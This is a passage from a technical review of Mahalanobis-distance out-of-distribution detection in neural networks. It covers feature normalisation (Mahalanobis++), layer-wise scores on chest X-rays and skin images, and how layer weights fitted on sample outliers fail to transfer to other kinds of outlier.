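The ordinary distance also performs inconsistently across networks. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compares two ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, an outlier dataset from which its creators removed images showing ImageNet classes. A SwinV2 transformer with 87.1% accuracy had an FPR95 of 58.2%, while a vision transformer with only 84.5% accuracy, trained with the augreg recipe of augmentation and regularisation, had an FPR95 of 31.3%.

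Müller and Hein traced the difference to the norm of the feature vector, its length $\lVert z\rVert$. If a class is Gaussian with many features, the squared norm stays close to

$$\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) + \lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$$

because the random deviations in many dimensions average out. In the simplest case, with 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, the norm is about 32 and varies by only about 2%. Müller and Hein sampled from the Gaussians that the detector had fitted to SwinV2's features, and the sampled norms were indeed concentrated. The norms of the real features varied much more, both within classes and between them, and had heavy tails. The norms of the augreg transformer behaved roughly as the Gaussian model predicts.

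In SwinV2, inputs with short feature vectors therefore got low Mahalanobis scores, whether or not they were ID. Many outliers had short vectors and went undetected. Detection improved when Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the outliers' feature vectors and got worse when they shortened them. This also explains the method's failure on very simple inputs, such as images of a single colour. These images often produce weak activations throughout the network, which lead to a short feature vector and a low score.

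Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its norm:

$$\hat z = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

The class means, the covariance and the distances are all computed from these unit-length vectors, so they depend only on the direction of the features. Normalization has no parameter to tune, and it also brings the data closer to a shared covariance. A measure of how much the classes' variances deviate from the pooled one fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2, but stayed at 0.05 for the augreg transformer.

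Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet networks on five outlier datasets. Normalisation lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% for the ordinary distance and from 41.8% to 38.9% for the relative distance. With the ordinary distance, it helped 41 of the networks. Two of the three exceptions were augreg transformers, whose norms needed no correction. For the larger of these two, FPR95 rose from 21.0% to 23.9%. They also tested 17 kinds of artificial noise, counting an FPR95 of 10% or more as a failure. The ordinary distance failed on 5, 10 and 14 kinds with three different networks, and on none after normalisation.

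Discarding the feature norm may still remove evidence that an input is an outlier. In *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) derive a connection between feature magnitude and output uncertainty, and treat both as signs of an outlier.

### Predicting how much to normalise

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, made normalisation a matter of degree. They replace the features with

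$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^\beta}$$

which keeps the direction of $z$ and changes its length to $\lVert z\rVert^{1-\beta}$. Setting $\beta=0$ leaves the features alone and $\beta=1$ gives Mahalanobis++. Vectors of length 4 and 16 become 2 and 4 with $\beta=0.5$, and 16 and 256 with $\beta=-1$. The best value varied widely between networks and between outlier datasets.

Pretraining changed the results as much as the choice of detector did. For one vision transformer, training on ImageNet-21k (a version with about 21,000 classes) before standard ImageNet cut the FPR95 of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance from 45.7% to 35.7%. For another transformer, EVA02, the same pretraining raised it from 37.6% to 40.8%. Classification accuracy predicted detection performance poorly. Networks also differed in which components were useful. Some came close to their best FPR95 with only the first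 few, while a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k did best with mainly the low-variance ones.

Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of the ID features that could predict such differences, and settled on two. The local intrinsic dimension, $m$, is the number of directions in which the data spread around a typical point. They estimate it at each point from the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ to its $k=50$ nearest neighbours, and average over the dataset:

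$$m(z) = -\left[\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1}$$

If data fill $m$ dimensions evenly, the number of neighbours within radius $r$ grows like $r^m$, and the formula recovers $m$ from that growth. The other property, $s$, is the slope of a line fitted to $\log\lambda_i$ against $i$, where $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the tied covariance. A steep slope means a few axes hold most of the variance. Across unmodified networks, a lower $m|s|$ was associated with better detection.

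To choose $\beta$ for a given network, Janiak and colleagues compute $m|s|$ on held-out training images for a grid of $\beta$ values between −2 and 2, then take the most pronounced turning point inside that range. The procedure needs no outliers, but the reasoning behind it is weak. The turning point is usually a peak, so the rule usually picks the highest product, whereas across networks the lowest products went with the best detection. They acknowledge that the pattern across networks may not hold within a single network. They also chose this product after correlating many candidate properties with detection results, so outliers did influence the design of the rule.

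The benefit was modest. Over 12 transformers, average FPR95 was 37.2% with raw features, 36.0% with unit-length features and 35.3% with the chosen $\beta$. The rule was useful mainly because it avoided harm. For the vision transformer trained on both versions of ImageNet, full normalisation raised FPR95 from 35.7% to 38.7%, but the chosen $\beta$ kept it at 35.8%.

### Atypical features and a different distribution

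Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no such refinement can repair the method. A feature distance measures how far an input's features are from those of the training images, but the user wants to know whether the input came from a different distribution, and an outlier can have ordinary features. They trained a small ResNet to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used dogs as outliers. The network classified its three classes with 95% accuracy, but the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was 0.537, barely above chance. The network could distinguish cats from vehicles without learning any features that separate cats from dogs.

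Li and colleagues divided the detector's error on four ImageNet networks into parts. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID images and outliers and counted its remaining error as irreducible, since no detector could separate indistinguishable features. They attributed much of the rest of the detector's error to irrelevant features. Keeping only the principal components that worked best for a given outlier dataset raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but components chosen for one outlier dataset made detection worse on others.

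The word "irreducible" is too strong. If ID points cluster around the origin and outliers lie in equal numbers on either side, no straight boundary can separate the groups, but distance from the origin separates them easily. The linear classifier also used only the penultimate layer, which may have lost information that earlier layers still hold. Neither criticism undermines the finding about irrelevant features.

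More fundamentally, they argue that a better model of the ID data can be a worse detector. Suppose ID inputs and outliers follow one-dimensional Gaussians with variance 1 and means 0 and 2, respectively. Scoring inputs by their distance from the true ID mean gives an AUROC of about 0.855. If the assumed mean is moved far below zero, the score ranks larger inputs as more outlying, and the AUROC rises to 0.921, the best possible. Li and colleagues observed something similar with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where detection improved steadily as they replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix.

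The best reply starts from the same example. Moving the mean helps only someone who knows that the outliers lie above it. If they had mean −2 instead, the AUROC would drop to 0.079. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is an outlier increases with the ratio

$$\frac{p(z \mid \mathrm{OOD})}{p(z \mid \mathrm{ID})}$$

and nobody can compute the numerator without assuming something about the outliers. If they are spread evenly over the feature space, the ratio ranks inputs by how improbable they are under the ID model. For a single Gaussian class, that is the Mahalanobis ranking. If the outliers instead follow one broad Gaussian around all the classes, the ratio leads to the relative distance. On this view both scores do address the right question, but under an assumption about the outliers that may be false.

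In practice, a classifier can also retain features that it doesn't need to separate its own classes, even though in principle its training doesn't require them. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment, the components that detected SVHN were nearly useless for classification. Li and colleagues grant that broad pretraining generally improves detection, but even with the largest network they tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, the linear classifier had an error above 5% on a near-OOD dataset.

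The remaining objection is serious because the best directions depend on the outliers, and ID data alone cannot reveal them. Tuning on outliers from the test distribution is tempting because it supplies this missing information.

### Comparison with other post-hoc detectors

Müller and Hein and Janiak and colleagues compared several detectors on the same five outlier datasets for ImageNet. KNN scores an input by its distance to nearby training features, and ViM combines features with logits. The average FPR95, in per cent, was:

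| Detector | 44 networks (2025) | 12 transformers (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.7 | 52.7 |
| KNN | 48.9 | 40.1 |
| ViM | 41.9 | 38.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 | 37.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8 | 37.2 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9 | 36.0 |
| Relative, unit-length features | 38.9 | 36.1 |
| Mahalanobis with chosen β | – | 35.3 |

The left column comes from the Mahalanobis++ paper and the right column from a paper by researchers with a rival method, where the gain from unit-length features is much smaller (1.2 points instead of 7.6). The choice of networks probably explains much of the difference. The 2025 set includes SwinV2 models, for which normalisation helps greatly, and a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, whose FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5% and which alone adds more than a point to the average gain.

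The relative distance is riskier than its average performance suggests. On an ordinary ResNet-50, it raised FPR95 from 49.5% to 62.5%, and it also worsened detection on two deeper ResNets. These networks have 2,048 features, but with 1,000 classes the relative score can use at most 999 combinations of them. The subtraction may therefore have removed useful signal.

Mahalanobis++ was the best detector for 30 of the 44 networks, though sometimes by a small margin. On the network with the lowest FPR95 overall, it missed 17.7% of outliers and ViM missed 18.0%. Small networks remain difficult. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis++ had the lowest FPR95 of the main detectors that Müller and Hein compared, but it still missed 72.92% of outliers.

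None of the Mahalanobis variants in the table needs outliers for tuning, and all of them use only the penultimate layer. Müller and Hein note that most researchers have stopped using the lower layers that Lee and colleagues included.

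## What each layer can detect

A detector that uses only the penultimate layer is simpler, but it can miss outliers that differ from the training data in ways the classifier has discarded by that layer. An earlier layer may still show the difference.

### From edges to classes

In a convolutional network, each activation in an early layer depends on a small patch of neighbouring pixels. Later layers combine these responses over larger areas. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2025) describes a progression from edges and simple textures to parts of objects and finally to categories.

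This progression suggests which layers should detect which outliers. Noise or an unfamiliar texture across the whole image changes early activations almost everywhere, so it shifts their averages. A new class may consist of familiar edges and textures in an unfamiliar arrangement, which only later layers can detect. An added object changes early activations only where it lies, and average pooling dilutes the change. If the object covers 5% of the image and changes a channel's activations there by $\delta$, the pooled feature moves by $0.05\,\delta$, which may be less than the normal variation between images.

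The last layers can miss even a new class if training did not lead them to represent it, as with the dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment.

Guglielmo and Masana checked the expected pattern on a ResNet18 (a ResNet with 18 layers) trained on CIFAR-10. Instead of the Mahalanobis distance they used the energy of each layer's activations $a_{\ell i}$:

$$E_\ell(x) = -T\log\sum_i e^{a_{\ell i}(x)/T}$$

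This is roughly the negative of the largest activation. No layer was best for every kind of outlier. Late layers tended to work best for outliers from new classes. On CIFAR-10 images with corruptions such as blur or noise, several layers did better than the logits, and the early layers looked like good candidates.

With the best hidden layer for each outlier dataset, the average AUROC was 90.25% on near-OOD images and 96.00% on far-OOD images, compared with 87.58% and 91.21% for the logits. These gains are optimistic because Guglielmo and Masana used the test outliers to choose the layer. They also used them to choose the direction of the score, since in some layers the outliers had lower energy than in-distribution images instead of higher.

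A detector that combines several layers can still miss outliers that those layers could detect. In the same comparison, a multi-layer Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 99.17% on handwritten digits, but only 61.29% on CIFAR-100 and 52.47%, close to chance, on images of textures.

### The depth curves of Lee and colleagues

Lee and colleagues included lower layers because of an experiment on a DenseNet, a convolutional network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers in its block. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and plotted the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score at successive depths for four kinds of outlier: Tiny ImageNet, LSUN, SVHN and images made with DeepFool, an attack that alters an image slightly so that the classifier mislabels it.

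Low-level features often separated the groups better than the final features did. Lee and colleagues name LSUN, Tiny ImageNet and DeepFool as examples, but not SVHN. They saw similar trends on a ResNet.

The DeepFool result fits the expected pattern, since the attack changes pixels but not the subject of the image. The results on Tiny ImageNet and LSUN fit less well, because both datasets show new classes or scenes and should be easiest to detect in late layers. They probably also differ from CIFAR-10 in low-level properties such as texture or sharpness, so a dataset's name is a poor guide to which layers detect its images best.

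Lee and colleagues concluded that a detector should combine the layers, with weights that suppress the ineffective ones. These weights help detect new outliers only if the same layers remain effective on them.

### Squares and rings on chest X-rays

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, tested whether they do. They trained a ResNet18 on chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset to distinguish an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung. They held out 10% of the scans as ID test images and made outliers by adding an artificial object at a random position to copies of these scans, so the ID images and the outliers differed only in the object.

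They measured the Mahalanobis score after every module of the network, where a module is a single operation such as a convolution, normalisation, ReLU or pooling step. Unlike Lee and colleagues, they estimated a separate covariance for each class.

The first objects were grey squares covering 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the image. Larger squares were easier to detect, and the earlier layers detected them best. The AUROC was poor at the last hidden layer, where most researchers measure the distance. Scores taken after a ReLU were generally better than those taken after the convolution and normalisation just before it.

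Detection of a white ring peaked at a different depth. Anthony and Kamnitsas then fitted layer weights for each object, using logistic regression on example outliers as Lee and colleagues had done. The best weights for one object worsened detection of the other. They concluded that searching for an optimal weighting may be ill-advised, because nobody can predict which outliers will appear once a classifier is deployed.

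### Why one weighted sum can fail

The conflict between squares and rings comes from adding the layer scores. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two scores that are independent and standard normal on ID inputs. If an outlier raises one score by 1 and lowers the other by 1 on average, the sum has the same distribution as for ID inputs. A detector based on the sum then catches outliers no more often than it wrongly flags ID inputs.

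Larger shifts make the problem clearer. The table shows the percentage of outliers that each of three detectors catches when it wrongly flags about 5% of ID inputs. The detector in the last column flags an input if either score exceeds 1.96.

| Average effect of the outliers | First score only | Sum of both scores | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score rises by 3 | 91 | 68 | 85 |
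| Second score rises by 3 | 5 | 68 | 85 |
| First rises by 3, second falls by 3 | 91 | 5 | 85 |
| Both rise by 1 | 26 | 41 | 31 |

Fitting weights on outliers like those in the first row puts all the weight on the first score. The resulting detector is excellent on those outliers but no better than chance on those in the second row. Separate thresholds give the best result only in the second row, but they don't fail badly on any row. The sum does better than separate thresholds when an outlier raises both scores slightly, because weak evidence from the two layers adds up.

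### Pacemakers and unseen sex

Anthony and Kamnitsas also tested real outliers. They labelled half of the frontal scans in CheXpert by hand to find those with pacemakers and those with no medical device. In one task, they trained networks to recognise fluid around the lungs, using scans without devices for training and scans with pacemakers as outliers. In the other, they trained on device-free scans of men and used device-free scans of women as outliers.

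They ran both tasks on a ResNet18 and on VGG16, an older convolutional network. The AUROCs, in per cent, were:

| Detector | Pacemakers, ResNet18 | Pacemakers, VGG16 | Unseen sex, ResNet18 | Unseen sex, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 58.4 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 56.6 |
| ODIN, tuned on outliers | 66.1 | 70.3 | 60.4 | 64.4 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 57.1 | 55.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |
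| Several layers, equal weights | 64.5 | 66.0 | 64.3 | 63.0 |
| The same without the last hidden layer | 71.4 | 67.4 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Best single layer, chosen on test outliers | 75.1 | 76.4 | 72.2 | 76.3 |

The last hidden layer was worse than the simple softmax baseline in all four columns. For pacemakers on the ResNet18, the best layer was 18 points better. That figure is an upper bound, since finding the layer required the test outliers, but it shows that at least one layer retained the information needed to detect them.

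Anthony and Kamnitsas call the equal-weight sum a "weighted combination" and credit it to Lee and colleagues, although every weight in it is 1. Its AUROC therefore does not show how well fitted weights would perform. Removing the last hidden layer raised the sum's AUROC by almost 7 points for pacemakers on the ResNet18. A single bad layer can hurt a sum of raw scores, because the layer whose scores vary most influences the total most.

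The real outliers followed a different pattern from the grey squares. Pacemakers were easiest to detect after module 51 of the ResNet18 and unseen sex after module 44, both well into the network but before its end.

### The multi-branch detector

Anthony and Kamnitsas responded by replacing the single sum with several detectors at different depths. They cut the network wherever it reduces the resolution of its feature maps, which gave four parts, or branches, in both networks. Within a branch $b$ containing the modules $L_b$, they standardise the layer scores $s_\ell$ and add them:

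$$s_b(x) = \sum_{\ell\in L_b}\frac{s_\ell(x)-m_\ell}{v_\ell}$$

Here $m_\ell$ and $v_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of the layer score on the training images. Subtracting $m_\ell$ shifts every input's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking. Dividing by $v_\ell$ gives each layer a weight of $1/v_\ell$, which prevents a layer with widely varying scores from dominating. These weights can be calculated without outliers.

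On the ResNet18, the four branches detected pacemakers with AUROCs of 61.9%, 66.2%, 69.6% and 76.1%, from shallowest to deepest. The deepest branch did slightly better than the best single layer. For unseen sex, the third branch was best. With only ReLU modules, and with input perturbation whose size Anthony and Kamnitsas tuned on outliers, the four branches scored 64.9%, 69.3%, 72.1% and 71.4%.

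The difference between the last two branches is small, and on VGG16 the deepest branch was the best for both tasks. The real outliers therefore give weaker support than the artificial objects to the claim that different outliers need different depths, but they are strong evidence against relying on the last hidden layer in these networks.

Each of the four detectors needs its own threshold. If each wrongly flagged 5% of ID inputs and their errors were independent, a system that flags an input whenever any detector does would wrongly flag 18.5%. To keep the combined rate at 5%, each detector would need a more lenient threshold than it would if used alone.

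Anthony and Kamnitsas searched a grid for thresholds that worked on pacemakers and unseen sex together, using a ResNet18 trained on the scans of men. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of ID inputs accepted and the share of outliers caught, in per cent:

| Detector | Both tasks | Unseen sex | Pacemakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, without the last hidden layer | 67.64 | 64.63 | 70.37 |
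| Optimised weights | 68.14 | 64.89 | 70.90 |
| Multi-branch, ReLU modules only | 71.40 | 67.26 | 75.16 |

Optimising the weights gained only half a point over equal weights, which suggests that fitting helps little when one set of weights must detect several kinds of outlier. The multi-branch system gained almost 4 points, but its thresholds were chosen on the same two tasks used to evaluate it, so Anthony and Kamnitsas describe the result as an attainable upper bound. They did not test the fixed thresholds on a third kind of outlier, so it is unknown whether the gain would hold there.

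### Rulers and coloured ink

A later experiment shows how much a rough idea of the outliers can help in choosing a layer. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) trained networks on photographs of skin lesions without rulers and used photographs with rulers as outliers. The X-ray study had suggested using early layers to detect simple shapes, so they measured the Mahalanobis score after module 5 and also tried the first branch. On a ResNet18, module 5 gave an AUROC of 76.9% and the first branch gave 80.7%, compared with 49.3% for the maximum softmax probability.

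Choosing the best layer required no search on images of rulers, but it did require knowing that the outliers would be simple added shapes. The first branch worked well on rulers, though it had been the worst of the four for pacemakers.

A layer that detects outliers well does not necessarily detect mistakes well. Anthony and Kamnitsas used the scores to separate correct diagnoses from wrong ones on breast ultrasound images. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 52.7%, compared with 66.3% for the maximum softmax probability. They report that the distance detected errors poorly at every layer.

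The same object can be easy or hard to detect depending on its colour. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that the Mahalanobis score detected red ink on skin images much better than black ink, with an AUROC 31.5% higher. Skin lesions are reddish, so the ink that resembled them was easier to detect.

To test whether this resemblance was the cause, they returned to chest X-rays. They trained one set of networks on normal scans, where the heart is bright, and another on scans with an artificially darkened heart. They then added small squares of varying brightness. The networks trained on normal scans detected bright squares better, and those trained on darkened hearts detected dark squares better. These results came from the best-performing layer, so a better choice of layer would not have removed the effect.

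They attribute this to the covariance of the network's features. Differences in ink colour lay mostly along high-variance directions, where the Mahalanobis distance gives deviations little weight. A direction's variance correlated moderately (0.47) with its sensitivity to colour.

### Transformers and text classifiers

The X-ray results come from two convolutional networks trained to separate two classes of greyscale images. Larger pretrained models may distribute information differently across their layers.

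*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) compared the layers of several pretrained image models, most of them vision transformers, with ImageNet as the ID data. Most models detected outliers best at or near the final layer. Using a single middle layer helped only occasionally, and only a little. Averaging the scores of several layers improved detection for CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, but made little difference for transformers trained on class labels. The most useful combinations of layers also differed between ID datasets.

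This is weaker evidence against the lower layers than it seems, because Meza De la Jara and colleagues did not use the Mahalanobis distance. They passed each layer's features through the model's final output stage and measured the confidence of the result. That stage was trained on the last layer's features, so its confidence may be unreliable on earlier ones. The Mahalanobis detector avoids this problem by estimating separate class means and covariance at every layer. *TrustMix* (2026), which uses all 12 blocks of a vision transformer, reports that intermediate features improve the Mahalanobis signal over the last layer alone in deeper architectures.

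For text, the best layer again depends on the outliers. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) plots the AUROC by layer for a classifier of film reviews and finds that the last layer is rarely the best. But across the whole benchmark of more than 180 pairs of ID and outlier datasets, the Mahalanobis score at the last layer had an average AUROC of 92%, while the plain mean of the scores from all layers had 74%. A method that compares an input's layer scores with those of the training texts reached 94%, so the other layers held some useful information. The last layer alone therefore did better than the equal-weight mean on text, although including it had worsened the equal-weight sum on chest X-rays.

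## How the layer weights are fitted on outliers

Weighting all layers equally worked better than using the last layer alone on chest X-rays but worse on text, so a detector that combines layers needs a way to choose the weights. Lee and colleagues fitted them on a sample of outliers, following earlier work on detecting adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Anyone who knows the attack can make as many adversarial examples as they need, but samples of future outliers are rarely available.

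### From layer scores to a single score

For each pair of an ID dataset and an outlier dataset, Lee and colleagues held back 1,000 images from each. They computed a Mahalanobis score for every image at the end of each block of the network, estimating the class means and tied covariance separately for each layer. Each image therefore has only a few scores. Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022), in *IGEOOD*, reran the detector on the same two architectures and had five scores per image for the 34-layer ResNet and four for the DenseNet, counting one from the first convolutional layer.

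A logistic regression then learns to tell the two kinds of image apart from these numbers alone. With layer scores $s_1(x), \dots, s_L(x)$, it models the probability that an image is an outlier as

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-b-\sum_{\ell}\alpha_\ell\, s_\ell(x)\right)}$$

The coefficients $\alpha_\ell$ are the layer weights and $b$ is an intercept. If $t_i$ is 1 for an outlier and 0 for an ID image, the standard loss for logistic regression is

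$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha, b) = -\sum_i \Big[t_i\log q(x_i) + (1-t_i)\log\big(1-q(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

Confident mistakes cost the most. An outlier with $q=0.5$ adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with $q=0.01$ adds 4.6. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to every layer weight is zero:

$$\sum_i \big(t_i - q(x_i)\big)\,s_\ell(x_i) = 0$$

Until the fit converges, it tends to raise a layer's weight if that layer gives high scores to outliers whose combined score is still too low, and to lower the weight if the layer gives high scores to in-distribution (ID) images whose combined score is too high.

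Lee and colleagues label ID images as positive and use negative distances. Both signs flip together, so the layer weights come out the same.

The detector's final score is the weighted sum $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell s_\ell(x)$. Lee and colleagues also describe the regression's output $q$ as the final score, but $q$ increases with the sum, so the two rank inputs identically and have the same AUROC. The intercept doesn't affect the ranking. It adjusts for the share of outliers in the tuning data, so a half-and-half mixture isn't a problem as long as the threshold comes from ID images. Lee and colleagues call the sum a weighted average, but the weights need not be positive or add up to 1.

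They trained the regression with nested cross-validation. This usually means splitting the 2,000 images into parts, say five, and setting one part aside. The other 1,600 images are split again to compare candidate settings, and the chosen setting is then tested on the 400 images set aside. The process repeats until each part has been set aside once.

The procedure protects against settings that suit only the particular images in the sample, but not against settings that suit only one kind of outlier. If the tuning outliers are all house numbers, for example, then the outliers in every part of the sample are house numbers too.

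### Perturbing the input

Before computing a layer score, the full detector moves the image slightly towards its nearest class:

$$\hat x = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x\, d_{\ell,\hat c}^2(x)\right)$$

Here $d_{\ell,\hat c}^2$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance at layer $\ell$ to the nearest class $\hat c$. The gradient measures how each pixel value affects this distance, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each effect, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient changes by exactly $\varepsilon$. ODIN makes a similar change to raise the softmax probability of the predicted class.

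The perturbation lowers the scores of ID images and outliers alike. For small $\varepsilon$, the new score is approximately

$$s_\ell(\hat x) \approx s_\ell(x) - \varepsilon\sum_j\left|\frac{\partial s_\ell}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

where $j$ runs over the pixel values. The perturbation therefore subtracts a multiple of the score's total sensitivity to the pixels, and $\varepsilon$ acts as the weight of that quantity. Subtracting it tends to help if the scores of ID images are more sensitive than those of outliers. Nothing guarantees this. Other things being equal, the gradient of a squared distance grows with the distance, which would make outliers the more sensitive group. Whether the perturbation helps depends on how the network responds to small changes in each kind of image.

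Lee and colleagues chose $\varepsilon$ from 11 values between 0 and 0.2, using the same ID images and outliers they used to fit the layer weights. All layers share one $\varepsilon$, but each layer has its own gradient, so a detector with five layers needs five perturbed copies of every input. Changing $\varepsilon$ changes all the layer scores, so the regression has to be refitted for each candidate value.

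They list two hyperparameters, the size of the perturbation and the choice of layers, and they fixed the layers at the ends of blocks in all experiments. They do not list the layer weights, although these are also fitted on the outliers.

### The ideal weights

A simple model shows what the regression learns. Suppose the layer scores of ID images follow a Gaussian with mean $m_0$ and covariance $S$, and those of outliers follow a Gaussian with mean $m_1$ and the same covariance. The algebra that connects Gaussian classes to softmax applies again, now with two classes. The quadratic terms cancel, and the log of the density ratio is linear in the scores:

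$$\log\frac{p(s \mid \mathrm{OOD})}{p(s \mid \mathrm{ID})} = \delta^\top S^{-1}s + \text{constant}, \qquad \delta = m_1 - m_0$$

The ideal weights are therefore

$$\alpha^* = S^{-1}\delta$$

Medical statisticians use the same formula to combine several biomarkers into one diagnostic score. *Transformation Discriminant Analysis for Constructing Optimal Biomarker Combinations* (Sewak, Siegfried and Hothorn, 2026) derives it as a special case of a more general method. Under these assumptions, no other way of combining the scores, linear or not, detects more outliers at a given false-alarm rate. Logistic regression converges to these weights as the sample grows, but it is less efficient than estimating the means and covariance directly. Sewak and colleagues put its relative efficiency at two-thirds for Gaussian data.

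ID images are enough to estimate $S$ and $m_0$. The difference $\delta$ also requires $m_1$, which comes from the tuning outliers, so different outliers generally give different weights.

The same model gives the AUROC of any set of weights on any kind of outlier. Hsu, Chang and Hsueh (2014), in *Biomarker selection for medical diagnosis*, start from the fact that a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian scores is itself Gaussian. If the test outliers differ from ID images by $\delta_{\text{test}}$, the weighted sum of a random outlier exceeds that of a random ID image by $\alpha^\top\delta_{\text{test}}$ on average, with variance $2\alpha^\top S\alpha$. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

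$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha^\top\delta_{\text{test}}}{\sqrt{2\,\alpha^\top S\,\alpha}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

### Two layers and two kinds of outlier

A hypothetical detector scores one early and one late layer. On ID images, the two layer scores are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. (Real scores are positive, but shifting them by a constant doesn't affect this example.) Outliers of type A, which might differ in texture, have mean scores of $(3, 0.5)$. Outliers of type B, which might show a new class in a familiar style, have mean scores of $(0, 2)$. Both types have the same spread as ID images.

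Since $S$ is the identity matrix, the ideal weights equal the difference in means. Fitting on type A gives weights of $(3, 0.5)$. The AUROC on type A is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{3\cdot 3 + 0.5\cdot 0.5}{\sqrt{2\,(3^2+0.5^2)}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{9.25}{4.30}\right) = \Phi(2.15) = 0.98$$

and the AUROC of the same detector on type B is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{3\cdot 0 + 0.5\cdot 2}{4.30}\right) = \Phi(0.23) = 0.59$$

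Fitting on type B gives weights of $(0, 2)$, so the early layer doesn't affect the score. The AUROC is $\Phi(4/\sqrt 8) = \Phi(1.41) = 0.92$ on type B and $\Phi(1/\sqrt 8) = \Phi(0.35) = 0.64$ on type A. Equal weights give $\Phi(3.5/2) = 0.96$ on type A and $\Phi(2/2) = 0.84$ on type B.

The differences are larger at a fixed threshold. If the threshold keeps 95% of ID images, the share of outliers caught is $\Phi(\alpha^\top\delta_{\text{test}}/\sqrt{\alpha^\top S\alpha} - 1.645)$:

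| Weights (early, late) | AUROC on A | AUROC on B | TNR at 95% TPR on A | TNR at 95% TPR on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted on A: (3, 0.5) | 0.98 | 0.59 | 92% | 9% |
| Fitted on B: (0, 2) | 0.64 | 0.92 | 13% | 64% |
| Equal: (1, 1) | 0.96 | 0.84 | 80% | 41% |

Fitting the layer weights on type A outliers raises AUROC on type A by 2 points and lowers it on type B by 25 points, compared with equal weights. A researcher who tunes and tests only on type A will miss the drop on type B.

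A larger sample of type A would not help with type B. With 1,000 images in each group, the standard error of each difference in means is $\sqrt{2/1000}$, or about 0.045, so the weights already fit type A closely. Small samples are a separate problem because with 20 images in each group, the standard error would be 0.32, and the late layer's true difference of 0.5 would be hard to distinguish from zero. *Optimizing the diagnostic power with gastric emptying scintigraphy at multiple time points* reports that fitted coefficients vary widely in small samples.

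### Correlated layers and negative weights

Real layer scores are likely to be correlated, since each layer builds on the output of earlier ones. Suppose the two scores in the example have a correlation of 0.5. The ideal weights for type A become

$$S^{-1}\delta = \frac{1}{0.75}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\ 0.5\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}2.75\\ -1\end{pmatrix}$$

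The late layer now has a negative weight, although type A raises its score. ID images with a high early score tend to have a high late score too, so subtracting part of the late score removes some of the early score's variation among ID images. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background distance for a similar reason.

The AUROC is 0.99 on type A and 0.28 on type B. The type B result is far worse than chance because the detector now rates an image as more ordinary when its late score is high.

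A negative weight can also arise without any correlation, if the tuning outliers have lower scores at some layer than ID images do. In SwinV2, many outliers had lower scores because their feature vectors were short. Again, the resulting detector treats inputs that look unusual at that layer as more likely to be ID.

Lee and colleagues expected the regression to give ineffective layers weights close to zero. This holds for independent scores, but when scores are correlated, a layer's weight doesn't reflect how well it detects outliers by itself. If type A did not affect the late score, so that $\delta = (3, 0)$, the weights would be proportional to $(3, -1.5)$. If type A raised the late score by 1.5, they would be proportional to $(1, 0)$, although the late layer by itself would have an AUROC of 0.86. A weight near zero means that the layer adds little to the others on the tuning outliers,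 but it may still be the only layer that detects some other type of outlier.

Correlation between scores usually reduces the benefit of combining them. *Optimizing the diagnostic power* describes a simulation in which the gain in AUROC shrank as the correlation rose and became small at about 0.7. The formula gives a similar result for layers of equal strength. If two layers each have an AUROC of 0.76, their best combination has an AUROC of 0.84 when they are independent and 0.78 when their correlation is 0.7. When layers differ in strength, correlation can increase the benefit, as in the example, where it slightly raised the best AUROC on type A.

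### Scale and regularisation

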